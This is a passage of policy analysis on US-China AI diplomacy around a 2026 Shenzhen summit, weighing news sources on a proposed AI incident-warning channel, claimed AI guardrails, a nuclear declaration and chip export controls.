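A week before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said it would advance the new dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to share methods of testing models. The official Chinese account of the meeting on 19 November, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), is less detailed. It records Xi's call to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control, and an agreement to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship. It does not mention the incident channel.

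BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) went further, stating that Trump and Xi had agreed on basic safeguards for AI. The Chinese account mentions no such agreement, and Trump spent part of the day arguing against regulation. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) described their approaches as contrasting. Unless either government publishes a text, it seems safer to assume that the two leaders discussed guardrails without agreeing on any.

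On the same day, Trump and Xi joined the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, in declaring that nuclear war must never be fought. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), and Putin said the declaration set no ambitious goals. Xinhua's *Xi chairs groundbreaking China-Russia-U.S. summit with Putin, Trump* (2026) lists its subjects as including nuclear risk, energy and reform of the United Nations, but not AI. The three leaders could repeat a sentence about nuclear war that Reagan and Gorbachev had agreed on in 1985, but Trump and Xi have no comparable sentence about AI.

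The United States had tightened its restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China shortly before the meeting. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes the friction this caused. Washington treats chips and incident warnings as separate subjects, but Beijing had hoped to use the September summit to reopen the question of export controls. A warning about a runaway agent is just as useful to China with the restrictions in place, but the government that tightened them was also asking Beijing to trust its warnings, and it did so in the same month as the promised exchange on AI.

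It is unclear whether the dialogue took place in November as planned. As of 17 November the governments had not announced a date, and they may count the conversation between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen as the dialogue. Three days after the Washington agreement, a spokesperson had said that China was willing to continue, as Xinhua reported in *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

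Trump and Xi are due to meet for a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami in December, but they are unlikely to agree on limits on AI. According to The Next Web, the United States asked the G20 countries around the start of September to write no AI rules, and China signed the resulting Carolina Principles. The missing details of the incident channel are a smaller matter that officials could settle in Miami or without a summit. But the trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and that will be a more urgent subject for the two presidents and for the trade teams that also handle AI.
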